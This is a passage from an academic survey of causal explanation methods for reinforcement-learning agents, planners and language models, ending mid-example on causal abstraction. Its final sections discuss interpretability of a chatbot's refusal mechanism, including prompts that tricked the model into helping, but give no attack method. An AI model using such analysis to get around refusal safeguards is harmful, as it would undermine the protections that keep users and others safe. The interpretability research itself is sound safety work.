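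The original method is partly defensible, because in reinforcement learning the effects of past actions shape the policy. If early offers often led to bad debts during training, and those debts lowered the reward, then the debts helped to cause the agent's habit of waiting, even if its policy depends only on the age of the account. A model of the environment can therefore help to explain how the agent learned its behaviour. But it doesn't show what the agent would do with a heavily indebted customer who opened her account ten years ago, which is probably what the bank most wants to know.

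### Comparing two futures

*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) had already proposed a method that needs no hand-drawn graph. In its example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why the agent goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The foil is a whole alternative policy, which the method has to construct.

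It starts from the agent's *action values*, written $Q_t(s,a)$, which estimate the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. It then adds a bonus for the actions the user asked about:

$$Q_f(s,a)=Q_t(s,a)+Q_I(s,a)$$

The bonus $Q_I$ is large enough near the current state to make the agent choose the user's route. Its weight, $e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$, falls with the distance $d$ from the current state, at a rate set by $\sigma$. At a distance of $3\sigma$ the weight is only about 0.0001, so the agent behaves as usual. The foil is therefore what this agent would do if it were induced to start differently, which is more realistic than forcing it to follow the user's route to the end.

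The method then simulates both policies using a *transition model*, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. Separate classifiers translate the simulated states into terms like "next to the monster", and the explanation lists the outcomes that occur under only one policy.

A transition model is also a causal model of the environment, because it predicts the effects of actions, including ones the agent didn't take. Unlike the StarCraft graph, it treats the state as a whole, without arrows between its parts. If nobody has written such a model, the method can learn one from the agent's experience, which makes the method easier to apply. But it has the same gap as the action influence model. The monster on the other route may explain why that route is worse, but the agent's action values are single numbers that don't show whether the monster, the traps or something else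 made them low.

Van der Waa and colleagues showed examples of these explanations to 82 people and asked which ones helped them most. People tended to prefer explanations of the agent's overall strategy to explanations of a single action, and they liked plenty of information. The study didn't test whether anyone understood the agent better. People may have found explanations of single moves trivial, because the best next move on such a simple grid was usually obvious.

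### Adding a model of the policy

In the follow-up to the StarCraft study, the researchers tried to address the problem with the original method by imitating the agent. They recorded which action the agent took in each state and trained a *decision tree* to predict it. A decision tree is a series of simple questions, such as whether the agent has more than two barracks, and each path through the questions ends in an action. They allowed the tree only as many endpoints as the agent had actions, which was four for StarCraft, so the tree could contain at most three questions.

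Even so, it predicted the agents' actions better than the action influence equations in all six tasks. The first column below gives the best result from three ways of fitting those equations.

| Task | Action influence equations | Small decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Picking up taxi passengers | 74.2% | 82.4% |
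| Landing a spacecraft | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Walking on two legs | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

So a small tree that modelled the agent's policy, with no information about how the environment works, predicted the agent's behaviour better. But because the tree learned from observation alone, it may rely on a variable that is only correlated with the one the agent uses. If customers with new accounts also tend to have low savings, a tree could imitate the bank's agent well by using savings, even though the agent uses account age. Changing the savings in a customer's file would reveal the mistake, but the researchers tested only how well the tree predicted ordinary behaviour.

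They also kept the causal graph and used it to filter the tree's explanations. In one example, the tree's explanation for building a depot is that the agent has four units and one barracks. Barracks aren't on the causal chain from depots to the reward, so the filter drops them, leaving only the units and the goal. This seems like a mistake. If the tree describes the agent accurately, the number of barracks did help determine its choice, and the filter removes a correct fact about the policy because it doesn't fit a model of the game.

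The new explanations also include a later action that the current one makes possible. The researchers had asked 30 people to explain the agent's behaviour in their own words, and many of their 240 explanations referred to what the agent would do next. Psychologists call a sequence in which one event makes another possible an *opportunity chain*. For example, a storm leaves water on the road, which makes it possible for ice to form, and someone slips on the ice. In the game, the agent trains marines to make an attack possible. A neural network predicts this later, or *distal*, action from the agent's recent history.

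In a study with 90 people, distal explanations led to significantly better predictions than no explanations in all three game scenarios. They were significantly better than the older causal explanations only in a collaborative task, where people had to choose their own next move to help the agent. In that task, people chose correctly 81% of the time after distal explanations, 50% after causal ones and 46% after none. The older explanations were significantly better than none in only one scenario, and on only one of the two statistical tests.

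The large gain in the collaborative task may have occurred because it is easier to work out how to help an agent when an explanation reveals which action it is preparing for. Knowing which actions enable others is useful causal information, but the neural network that found it was only predicting sequences of actions. The causal graph was used to reject predictions that weren't on the right chain.

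### Learning the causal structure

Later work has reduced the need for a hand-drawn graph. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add a small random nudge to each of an agent's actions and observe how the total reward changes. They use the results to fit a causal model with only two variables:

$$Y=\alpha Z+\text{noise}$$

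Here $Y$ is the total reward and $Z$ is a single cause that summarises everything the agent did and encountered. The method learns to calculate $Z$ from these details so that the small model responds to nudges in much the same way as the full system. For one class of systems, a perfect summary, if one exists, is provably unique except for changes of scale and starting point. Without such a guarantee, two summaries could fit equally well and explain the agent's failures differently.

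One test of the method used agents that swing a pendulum upright. One agent did better when swinging clockwise than anticlockwise. The task is the same in both directions, so the difference had to come from the agent's policy, and a model of the environment alone could not have explained it. Another agent kept letting the pendulum tip over at the top and then swung it all the way round again. The method correctly showed that pushing the other way near the top would have helped.

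In a simulation of a robot arm playing table tennis, the learned summary showed that the arm earned high rewards when it swung back before the ball arrived, and low ones when it swung forward too early. It also suggested that the robot had trouble with balls near the outer edge of the table and balls that bounced close to the net. The researchers checked this against 400 balls that the robot had missed and found a similar pattern.

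Kekić and colleagues draw their explanations from real interventions. These explanations cover the agent and its environment together, because the agent keeps reacting to the consequences of each nudge. The researchers explain why a policy succeeds or fails overall, but not why a robot swung early at one particular ball. That would require knowing what in the robot's view of the ball led to the swing, which nudging its arm doesn't reveal.

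In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) instead use the agent's internal state to explain its actions. One of their examples is an aircraft that follows another in formation. They add layers to an existing policy to turn its internal state into four concepts pilots use, such as "climb" and "lead pursuit", and calculate the action from those concepts alone. Training penalises the system if an inactive concept could affect the action, or if the active ones don't add up to what an expert would do. This is meant to ensure that when a manoeuvre is attributed to "climb", that concept contributed to it and wasn't just active at the same time.

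This is a model of the system but not of its environment, the reverse of the StarCraft graph. It can show that the aircraft pitched up because "climb" was active, but not what would have happened if the aircraft had stayed level. The new layers also form a new policy, trained to perform like the old one. Unless engineers fly the aircraft with the new policy, the explanations describe an imitation of the policy in use, as the explanations from the decision tree do.

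*Causal Explanations Over Time* (Rödling, Zečević and colleagues, 2025) presents explanations that stretch over time as a tree of reasons, each of which can have earlier reasons. A patient's poor mobility today may come from poor health today, which partly comes from poor health last year. The paper also builds trees for two agents in a simple coin-collecting game, and the differences between the trees reveal differences in how the agents play. The method still needs a causal graph, either from an expert or estimated from data. It also explains why a value is high or low compared with a population statistic such as the average, which may not be the comparison a listener has in mind.

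### Must a capable agent have learned a causal model?

All the methods that use a model of the environment would be better justified if the agent had learned that model too. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that under certain conditions it must have. In their theorem, an agent makes a decision whose result also depends on the environment. Someone changes the environment, for example by fixing one variable at a certain value, and tells the agent what has changed but doesn't let it practise. If the agent still makes the best decision after every such change, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the result. The theorem excludes only some finely balanced environments.

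The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a lending program gains 1 if it lends to someone who repays, loses 1 if it lends to someone who defaults, and gets 0 if it doesn't lend. It should lend whenever the chance of repayment is above one half. We want to know what it has learned about $q$, the chance that an applicant would repay if someone gave her a job. We tell the program that she will get a job with probability $p$, and that otherwise something will happen to make her default. Her chance of repaying is then $pq$, so the program should lend only when $p$ is above $1/(2q)$. If it stops lending when $p$ falls below 0.625, we can infer that $q$ is 0.8.

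More questions of this kind reveal more of the model. The blog post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that the agent has to know how the direct causes of its result affect that result, how their own causes affect them, and so on back through the environment. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best, the reconstructed model is only approximately right, and for small shortfalls its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall.

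Richens and Everitt illustrate the result with a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment she hasn't seen used before. To keep judging their risks well without practice there, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI that could do the same would need to have learned a similar causal model.

The original theorem doesn't cover ordinary reinforcement learning, because it assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. The lending program fits only if getting a loan doesn't change whether someone can repay it. The assumption is false for an agent that builds barracks. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version of the theorem for agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot that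 moves around a factory and handles tools.

A sequel by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), *General agents contain world models*, is about agents that can pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. Their algorithm gives the agent a choice between two goals and watches which one it pursues. A capable agent goes for the one it is more likely to achieve, so enough of these choices reveal how likely each action is to lead to each state. If $P$ is the true probability of one such step and $\hat{P}$ the estimate, then

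$$|\hat{P}-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $n$ is the largest number of subgoals the agent can handle in a row and $\delta$ measures how far it falls short of the best possible success rate. For an event with probability 0.5 and a perfect agent, 51 subgoals are enough to get within 0.1 of the truth, and 201 are enough to get within 0.05. The researchers also prove that nothing can be recovered from agents that care only about the immediate result of an action, which can do perfectly well without any such model.

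The agents in their experiments failed completely at some goals, so the formula guaranteed nothing about them. The algorithm still recovered a fairly accurate model on average. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) explains part of why this is possible. It proves that an imperfect agent can't be reliably competent at every goal, but that if it does well on goals involving a particular step, its model of that step must be accurate. An agent may therefore have learned some parts of its environment well and others badly.

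The model in the sequel also contains less causal information than a graph like the one for StarCraft. It gives the effects of actions, but if two features of the state always change together, it may not show which affects the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs more causal knowledge to cope with new environments than with new goals. An experiment in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) is consistent with this conclusion. When a learned model had access to the whole scene, adding the correct causal graph made no difference to its errors, given the same training data. The graph helped when the model had access to only part of the scene or when the layout changed.

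### Does the agent use what it has learned?

These theorems would largely answer the objection to action influence models if the agent were perfectly robust. Such an agent makes the best choice under every change, so if a change had made barracks the better choice, the agent would have built them. An explanation of why its action was good would therefore also correctly describe when it would have acted differently.

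Real agents aren't like this, and people most want explanations when an agent does something strange. The pendulum agent that was worse at swinging anticlockwise is one example. Nobody has shown that the StarCraft agent could cope with changes to the game, so we can't assume it had learned the graph its designers drew for it.

An agent may learn a model without using it to make decisions. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. Someone could reconstruct a city's street map by asking a taxi driver for her route between every pair of addresses. She might work out each route from a map in her head, or she might have memorised them all. Her answers and the resulting map would be the same either way, but "she turned left because she saw that the next street was a dead end" would be true only if she had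 worked out the route.

The reconstruction also takes a great many queries, and an explainer who can query an agent that often can usually test the decision directly. For example, we could give the StarCraft agent three depots instead of one and see whether it builds barracks. The result would show what the policy depends on in this case, whether or not the agent has a model of the game.

To find out what would have happened if the agent had built barracks, we can go back to a saved position in the game, make the agent build them and let it play on, repeating this several times if the game involves chance. Nobody has to draw a causal graph to do this. The bank can't replay a customer's last six months with an earlier loan offer, so it would have to rely on a model of how customers respond to loans, or on records of similar customers who did get an early offer.

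## Explaining agents that plan

A *planner* is a program that takes a goal and a list of possible actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, preferably using as few resources as possible. Each action has *preconditions*, which must hold before the agent can take it, and *effects*, which are the changes it makes. The list of actions is already a model of the environment, because we can use it to compute what would follow from an action the agent didn't take.

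We had to ask whether learned agents use the models that researchers can extract from them. A planner, by contrast, uses its model by design, since it chooses actions by predicting what they would lead to. We mostly don't need a further causal model to explain why a plan is a good one, but we are more likely to need one to explain why the planner settled on it.

### Asking for the other route

Suppose a robot has to take a parcel from a depot to a customer. It can go by A or by B, but the road from B has a locked gate.

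| Action | Preconditions | Effect | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from depot to A | At depot | At A | 4 |
| Drive from A to customer | At A | At customer | 5 |
| Fetch gate key | At depot | Has key | 5 |
| Drive from depot to B | At depot | At B | 2 |
| Drive from B to customer | At B, has key | At customer | 4 |

The planner chooses A, which takes 9 minutes, and a user asks, "Why not go by B?" Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) answer such questions by adding the user's suggestion to the problem as a constraint and rerunning the planner, a method they describe in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*. The new plan has to go by B, so the robot fetches the key, drives to B and then drives to the customer, which takes 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 minutes. The user compares the two plans and sees that her route needs a key and takes 2 minutes longer.

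She may then ask why the robot has to fetch the key. If she adds a second constraint, that the robot must go by B without the key, no plan is possible. She can keep adding constraints until she is satisfied with the explanation or prefers one of the new plans.

Forcing the planner to use a particular route is an intervention on its choice. The planner then computes the rest of the plan as usual. Like replaying StarCraft from a saved position, this needs no hand-drawn causal graph, but it runs in the planner's model, whereas the StarCraft replay runs in the game itself. The user can only ask about things the planner's model includes, so she can't ask about a road that isn't on the robot's map.

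Krarup and colleagues first studied what people ask about plans. Fifteen people watched videos of three planning problems and asked 168 questions, 157 of them "why" questions. The researchers classified 151 of the 168 as contrastive. This is weaker evidence than it looks for Miller's claim that people ask for contrasts, because 75 of the 151 went into the category "Why is action A used in the plan, rather than not being used?", and any question about why an agent did something can be put that way. The other 76 involved a more specific alternative, such as a different action, order or time.

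In a second study, 20 volunteers questioned a plan for two warehouse robots. Half saw each new plan next to the original with the differences and costs highlighted, and the other half saw the two plans without highlighting. When asked how far they agreed with statements about the explanations, such as that they were satisfying, the first group typically answered "somewhat agree" and the second group was typically neutral. The difference was statistically significant, but the reported p-value seems to have been calculated as if each person's several answers were independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

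Miller complains that many systems answer contrastive questions with two complete explanations, one of the fact and one of the foil, without working out the difference. The volunteers seemed to like having the difference pointed out. But the study didn't test whether they understood the plan better, and some wanted more than a comparison. One expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else". The user can see from the two delivery plans that B is slower, but she has to work out for herself that the gate is the reason. This is easy with five possible actions but may be hard with hundreds.

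The comparison can also reveal that the planner chose badly. Planners often return a reasonably good plan because finding the best one would take too long. When Krarup and colleagues tested their method on 840 computer-generated questions, some of the constrained plans were better than the originals, and one took a third less time. In such cases, the reason the planner chose the original must lie in how it searched, not in the environment. Perhaps a rule of thumb led it away from the better plan. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't directly address questions about the planning process. So the planner's model of the environment fully explains its choice only if the planner reliably finds the best plan.

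### Correcting the listener's picture

Now suppose the user doesn't know about the gate. She thinks that going by B takes 6 minutes, so the robot's route looks wasteful to her. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, argue that an explanation should correct such misunderstandings, a process they call *model reconciliation*. The best explanation is usually the smallest set of corrections that makes the robot's plan look optimal to the user:

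$$\min_{E}\ |E|\quad\text{such that}\quad C(\pi^*,M_H+E)=\min_{\pi}\,C(\pi,M_H+E)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the robot's plan, $M_H$ is the user's model of the task, $E$ is a set of corrections to it, and $C(\pi,M)$ is the cost of plan $\pi$ under model $M$.

Our user only needs to be told that the road from B requires a key. With that correction, going by B takes 11 minutes in her model, so A is better. If she also thinks the drive to A takes 3 minutes instead of 4, the explanation doesn't need to correct that mistake, because it doesn't affect which route is best. But if she thinks she could fetch the key in 1 minute, B would still take only 7 minutes in her model, and she would need a second correction.

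These explanations are selective, and they are contrastive because they compare the plan with every other plan. They also convey causal information directly, since the robot's user learns a rule about what an action requires, whereas the bank told Maya a fact about her application.

Chakraborti and colleagues describe Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, or it may fall over. A user who thinks it can drive off right away doesn't know three things: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Telling the user the first is enough to justify a plan in which the robot picks up a block, tucks its arm and moves.

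But if the user later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan will look impossible to her, since she still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers it. To prevent true information from undoing an explanation in this way, the researchers define a longer kind of explanation that no further correction can undo. Here, it would add that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

Several sets of corrections may tie for smallest. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), people value some of these sets more than others even when they are equivalent in theory, so choosing well among them requires knowledge of the listener. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) nevertheless keeps the basic definition of an explanation as an update that makes the robot's plan optimal in the person's mental model.

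Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on people in a second paper, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In the first experiment, 22 people played a search-and-rescue robot and explained its routes to a teammate whose map was wrong about where rubble blocked the way. Most of those who could say as much as they liked listed every difference between the two maps, while most of those who had to be brief gave the smallest set of differences that justified the route. However, the task was to annotate a map, so the experiment shows how people choose among corrections, not that they would naturally explain a plan by correcting someone. Many participants also added comments, and some compared the route's cost with that of alternatives.

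In the second experiment, 27 people looked at the robot's routes on a map that might be wrong and judged whether each route was the best possible or merely workable. They earned points for correct answers and could spend a few on an explanation. Most of those who asked for one then judged correctly. Every explanation gave map corrections of some kind, so we can't tell whether another kind of explanation would have worked as well.

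Model reconciliation requires the robot to know what the user believes, and the user to be able to work out the best plan from her corrected beliefs. People often can't be sure they have found the best plan. Participants paid for an explanation in about a third of cases where the route was already the best one on their own map. Krarup's method avoids both requirements because the user reveals what she believes through her questions, and the planner does the calculations.

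### Modelling how the agent chooses

Some researchers add an explicit causal model of the choice itself. Miller does this in a small, abstract planning example, which can be restated in terms of deliveries. A van can deliver parcels 1 and 3 if it has fuel, and an electric bike can deliver parcels 2 and 3 if its battery is charged. A third action charges the bike. Miller's graph represents why the planner selects an action, so its arrows run from goals and preconditions to actions, whereas the arrows in a model of the environment would run from actions to deliveries.

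Suppose parcels 1 and 3 are due, and both vehicles are ready. The planner sends the van, and someone asks why it didn't send the bike. The answer is that parcel 1 was due and parcel 2 wasn't. A listener who already knew that parcel 1 was due needs to hear only that parcel 2 wasn't.

This example contains a mistake. By Miller's equations, the planner sends the bike whenever parcel 2 or parcel 3 is due and the battery is charged. Parcel 3 is due, so by the equations both vehicles go. A sensible planner would send only the van, which can deliver both parcels, but the equations don't include what the other vehicle will already have delivered. This is easy to fix, but it shows the risk that a second model may not match the planner.

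Miller's last case connects his approach with model reconciliation. In it, only parcel 2 is due, the battery is flat, and the planner charges the bike instead of sending it out. An observer who knows the goals and the rules can infer that the battery was flat, so there is nothing to explain. If she doesn't know that the bike needs a charged battery, she has to learn that rule, which is the kind of correction Chakraborti and colleagues would give her.

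Nashed and Goldman (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, avoid a mismatch by turning the planner's own calculation into a causal model. They study planners for actions with uncertain results, which choose by estimating the value of each state:

$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

$T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, $R$ is the reward for that step, and $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. Each of these quantities except $\gamma$ becomes a variable that we can change to see whether the agent would act differently. The method then applies one of Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions of a cause. Depending on which variables we examine, it can explain an action by rewards, probabilities, the value of future states or features of the current state.

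In one test, a robot on a grid could head for several goals or stop for repairs. When it lost one point for each repair, its decision to turn left depended on the rewards at two of the goals. When it gained two points for each repair, one of those rewards no longer mattered, because the robot would get repaired over and over and never reach that goal. The explanation revealed a badly designed reward, which a comparison of two routes might not have done.

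This causal model defines which changes count as causes and provides a systematic way to search for them, including cases where several things have to change together. Strictly speaking, it adds no knowledge, since anyone with access to the planner could change a reward and run it again. The work also includes approximate methods, because the exact search soon becomes too slow for large problems.

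In a later experiment, 189 people watched three clips of a simulated car on a highway. After each clip, they ranked seven explanations for a manoeuvre, four from the new causal method and three from older methods based on rules of thumb. In all three comparisons between explanations of the same type, people preferred the causal one. But as in the StarCraft study, the causal explanations may have done better just because they gave more information. For example, one older explanation was that the car moved right because it was in the left lane. The causal version added that the car was 2 seconds from a collision and that the right lane was empty.

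### When the agent has no model of its surroundings

Many robots follow a *behaviour tree*, a branching set of checks and actions, instead of searching for a plan. A "sequence" branch runs its steps in order until one fails, much as Maya's bank stopped at the fraud screen. A "fallback" branch tries its steps in order until one succeeds. The tree determines what the robot does in any situation, but it doesn't include a model of the effects of the robot's actions.

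Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, automatically build a causal model from a behaviour tree. The model has variables for whether each step ran, whether it succeeded and, for action steps, what it decided. The causal links between these variables come from the tree's structure. People have to specify which facts each step reads or changes and how those facts affect one another.

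The method answers "why A and not B?" by changing one variable at a time until B would have happened, and it tries combinations if no single change is enough. For example, a robot that runs memory exercises might explain that it ended the session because the user's frustration was 0.8, and that it would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or below. In Maya's case, the method would not identify the fraud flag alone as the cause, because it never holds one step at its actual value while changing another. Like an input counterfactual, it would show her what has to change but not which check caused the refusal.

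Love and colleagues tested the method by changing one starting condition in a simulation and asking why the robot then behaved differently. The method found the changed condition in all 687 cases with randomly generated trees and all 196 cases with the memory exercise. This is expected, because the method searches thoroughly through the same rules that the simulation follows. The test shows that the software works, but not that its assumptions about people are correct. For example, if the model leaves out the effect of confusion on engagement, the method can't identify confusion as the reason a robot tried to regain someone's attention.

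The method also leaves most of the choice between explanations to someone else. For each question about the memory exercise, it produced about ten explanations on average and sometimes as many as 37. None of these explanations has been tested on people yet.

They gave the same information to two language models, which identified the changed condition in only 6% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. They conclude from this that explicit causal modelling is needed. But the language models were small, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and had to answer from a written description without being able to run the tree. The clerk at the bank could not have done much better if she'd had to guess what the program would do instead of re-entering the application.

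*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and Lucas, 2023) presents a method for explaining the decisions of an autonomous car that shares the road with other vehicles. A causal graph drawn in advance would suit this task badly because the relevant vehicles keep changing and react to one another. The method requires only a probabilistic simulator of the traffic. It simulates alternative versions of events to find which causes mattered most to the car's decision. For instance, if the car usually stays in its lane in simulations where the vehicle ahead doesn't brake, the braking helps explain why the car changed lanes.

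In simulated tests, the method identified the causes correctly even with many other vehicles around. People rated its explanations as highly as good ones from other participants, and the explanations increased their trust in autonomous vehicles. The simulated tests are better evidence that the explanations are accurate than the ratings or the increase in trust.

This method doesn't require a list of variables and arrows, but its simulator must still predict what would happen if another driver behaved differently. The simulator is a causal model in a looser sense, like the probabilistic programs for colliding balls.

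### Goals and beliefs

On a rival view, people want to know what an agent was trying to do and what it believed, not how any of this machinery works. This view suits *belief-desire-intention* agents, whose programmers give them explicit beliefs about their surroundings, desires (goals they may pursue) and intentions (plans they have committed to). Miller mentions Winikoff's system for debugging such agents, which supports questions like "Why don't you believe ...?" In these terms, the delivery robot went by A because it wanted to deliver the parcel quickly and believed that the other road had a locked gate.

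The robot chose A rather than B because of its belief about the gate. Its goal alone doesn't explain the choice, because both roads lead to the customer and the robot would have had the same goal if it had taken B. The belief is about what taking B requires. So once the question has a foil, the explanation needs the same causal information as before.

Stating the goal is sometimes enough to explain an agent's action. If someone asks why a robot got into a lift, "to deliver a parcel on the fourth floor" is a good answer, but it would baffle someone who didn't know what lifts do. The explanation relies on that causal knowledge without stating it, just as people leave out oxygen when they explain a fire.

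A goal explanation also implies that the goal helped produce the action. With a planner, we can check this by deleting the delivery from its list of goals and running it again. Planners are the easiest case for philosophers who think programs can have reasons, because a planner's goals and beliefs are written down where people can find and change them. With a learned agent, the goal may be only an observer's guess.

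These studies offer little evidence that people prefer explanations that refer to goals. In Nashed and Goldman's driving study, participants ranked explanations based on the traffic situation above those based on rewards, which are the closest thing to goals in that system. But everyone knows that a car should avoid crashing, so explanations that mentioned this may not have helped. By contrast, when people explained the StarCraft agent's actions in their own words, they often mentioned what it was about to do.

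Talking about beliefs does have the clear advantage of allowing for the robot being wrong. Suppose someone has left the gate open today, and the user knows it. "The road from B requires a key" is now false, and correcting her picture to match the robot's would replace a true belief with a false one. "The robot believes that the road requires a key" is still true, and still explains its choice. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this by letting the person argue back. Here, she should tell the robot that the gate is open, so that it can deliver the parcel in 6 minutes.

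## Testing explanations of language models by intervention

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Unlike a planner, it contains no written list of goals and beliefs. But anyone who can use the model can change the prompt and see how the output changes, and anyone who has its weights can also alter the numbers it computes partway through a run.

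Testing by intervention removes most of the need for a separate causal model when the question is about prompts. To explain what happens inside the network, researchers still have to decide what its parts are, and different choices can lead to conflicting explanations that pass the same tests.

### Running the other prompt

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling program picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Suppose the bank has a language model read loan applications and write "approve" or "refuse". For one application, the model had a 60% chance of writing "refuse", and it did. What would it have written if the application had listed a higher income?

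Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, answers that we should put the higher income in the prompt and run the model. A language model is literally a causal system, since giving it a prompt causes it to produce an output. If it writes "refuse" 40% of the time for the altered prompt, there is a 40% chance that it would have refused her. In general,

$$P^*(y^*\mid x,y,x^*)=P(y^*\mid x^*)$$

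The left side is the probability that the model would have written $y^*$ if the prompt had been $x^*$, given that the actual prompt was $x$ and the actual output was $y$. The right side is the probability that the model writes $y^*$ when given $x^*$.

The actual output doesn't affect the answer, which is unusual. With the gas grill, the diner had to infer the outside conditions from the steak before working out what else could have happened. Beckers proves that we can skip this step for a language model if we treat its lottery as truly random. Every token depends on the whole prompt, so changing the prompt changes the conditions for every draw, and we can't learn anything about the new draws from the original ones. We can then answer a question from the top level of Pearl's ladder with no more information than we need for one from the bottom.

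*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) had treated the lottery differently. Both papers treat its random numbers as outside conditions, so asking what the model would have written means changing the prompt and keeping the same random numbers. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model says that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If we replace "blue" with "purple" and let the model continue with new random numbers, it might thank us for asking. With the original numbers, it writes that purple is the colour of lavender.

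To make this possible, the sampling program adds a random number $U_t$ to the logarithm of each token's probability $p_t$, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{next token}=\arg\max_t\,(\log p_t+U_t)$$

If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen exactly as often as its probability requires. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator to reuse the numbers. Ravfogel and colleagues instead infer likely numbers from a finished text, which is the abduction step.

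The fixed-noise method gives a 67% chance that the model would still have refused our applicant, while Beckers's method gives 40%. With only two possible tokens, any random numbers that produce "refuse" at a probability of 40% also produce it at 60%. So two-thirds (0.4/0.6) of the draws that led to a refusal at 60% would still have led to one at 40%. The gap is much wider if a model has 1,000 equally likely outputs under either prompt, because fixing the noise guarantees the same output, while rerunning the model repeats it only once in 1,000 times.

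*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that fixing the noise always raises the probability of the token that was originally produced. Fixing the noise helps researchers separate the effect of one change to a text from random variation. Ravfogel and colleagues used it to study methods that change a model's behaviour by altering its internals, and found considerable side effects. For example, an intervention aimed at gender also changed unrelated sentences. But Beckers points out that the bias towards the original token is unhelpful when searching for input counterfactuals, because the goal is to find a small change to the prompt that leads to a different output.

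The fixed-noise method also requires choosing a sampling program, and the model's behaviour can't settle which one to use because many programs produce the same probabilities. Beckers constructs two such programs that disagree completely about a counterfactual, with the output certain to have changed under one and certain not to have changed under the other. Ravfogel and colleagues accept that this choice matters and defend theirs partly by its long use in research on how people choose. Beckers argues against settling the choice by looking at how the computer actually generates its random numbers. It calculates them from something like the time of day, so what the model would have written might depend on whether it was Tuesday or Wednesday, and he thinks hardly anyone means to ask about that.

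Beckers's method seems better for explaining a refusal. It works on commercial models whose sampling programs outsiders can't change, and it explains why the chance of refusal was 60% rather than 40%, which is the contrastive question with an interesting answer. But it covers only changes to the prompt, so it can't show the applicant what happened inside the network as it processed her application.

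### What a claim about refusal needs

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out what the parts of a network do. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that this research often runs into trouble because its claims are about a higher level of Pearl's ladder than its evidence. Their main example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. The evidence concerns its *activations*, the numbers the network computes between the prompt and the output.

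| Level | Test | What success supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Predict refusals from the activations in one layer | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Replace those activations and count refusals | Changing this layer changes refusals under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the change will work against new tricks |
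| Counterfactual | Take one prompt that tricked the model into helping, and find a change that would have made it refuse | This change would have led to a refusal in this run | The same change would work for other prompts |

The top row is the easiest to misread, because a simple classifier can predict refusals from a layer's activations even if that layer doesn't cause them. An earlier layer may represent something else, such as a rude tone, that affects both this layer and the refusal.

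Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them. Roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. This was a pilot study, and the researchers had to infer the strength of most claims from verbs like "encodes", which some authors may use loosely. So the result is better evidence that the field's language is unclear than that half of its findings are wrong.

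They also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for claims about a single run. A researcher can use the network's own computation as the causal model by running the same prompt twice, changing one set of activations the second time, and comparing the output probabilities.

Deciding what to hold fixed is harder. Suppose one part of the network produces a refusal, and a second part would have produced it if the first had failed. Switching off the first part, like removing Maya's fraud flag, doesn't change the outcome. To show that the first part caused this refusal, we would have to switch it off while holding the second part at its original activations. Conversely, Joshi and colleagues point out that finding a part that can change the behaviour doesn't show that the behaviour depends on that part alone, because other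 routes through the network may work equally well.

### Swapping a number inside a sum

Karimi calls mechanistic interpretability an example of successful, exact causal discovery, but thinks people need causal abstraction to make sense of the billions of small steps involved. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory and includes a test of whether a simpler model is right.

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, and we think it does so in two steps:

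- subtotal = first number + second number
- total = subtotal + third number

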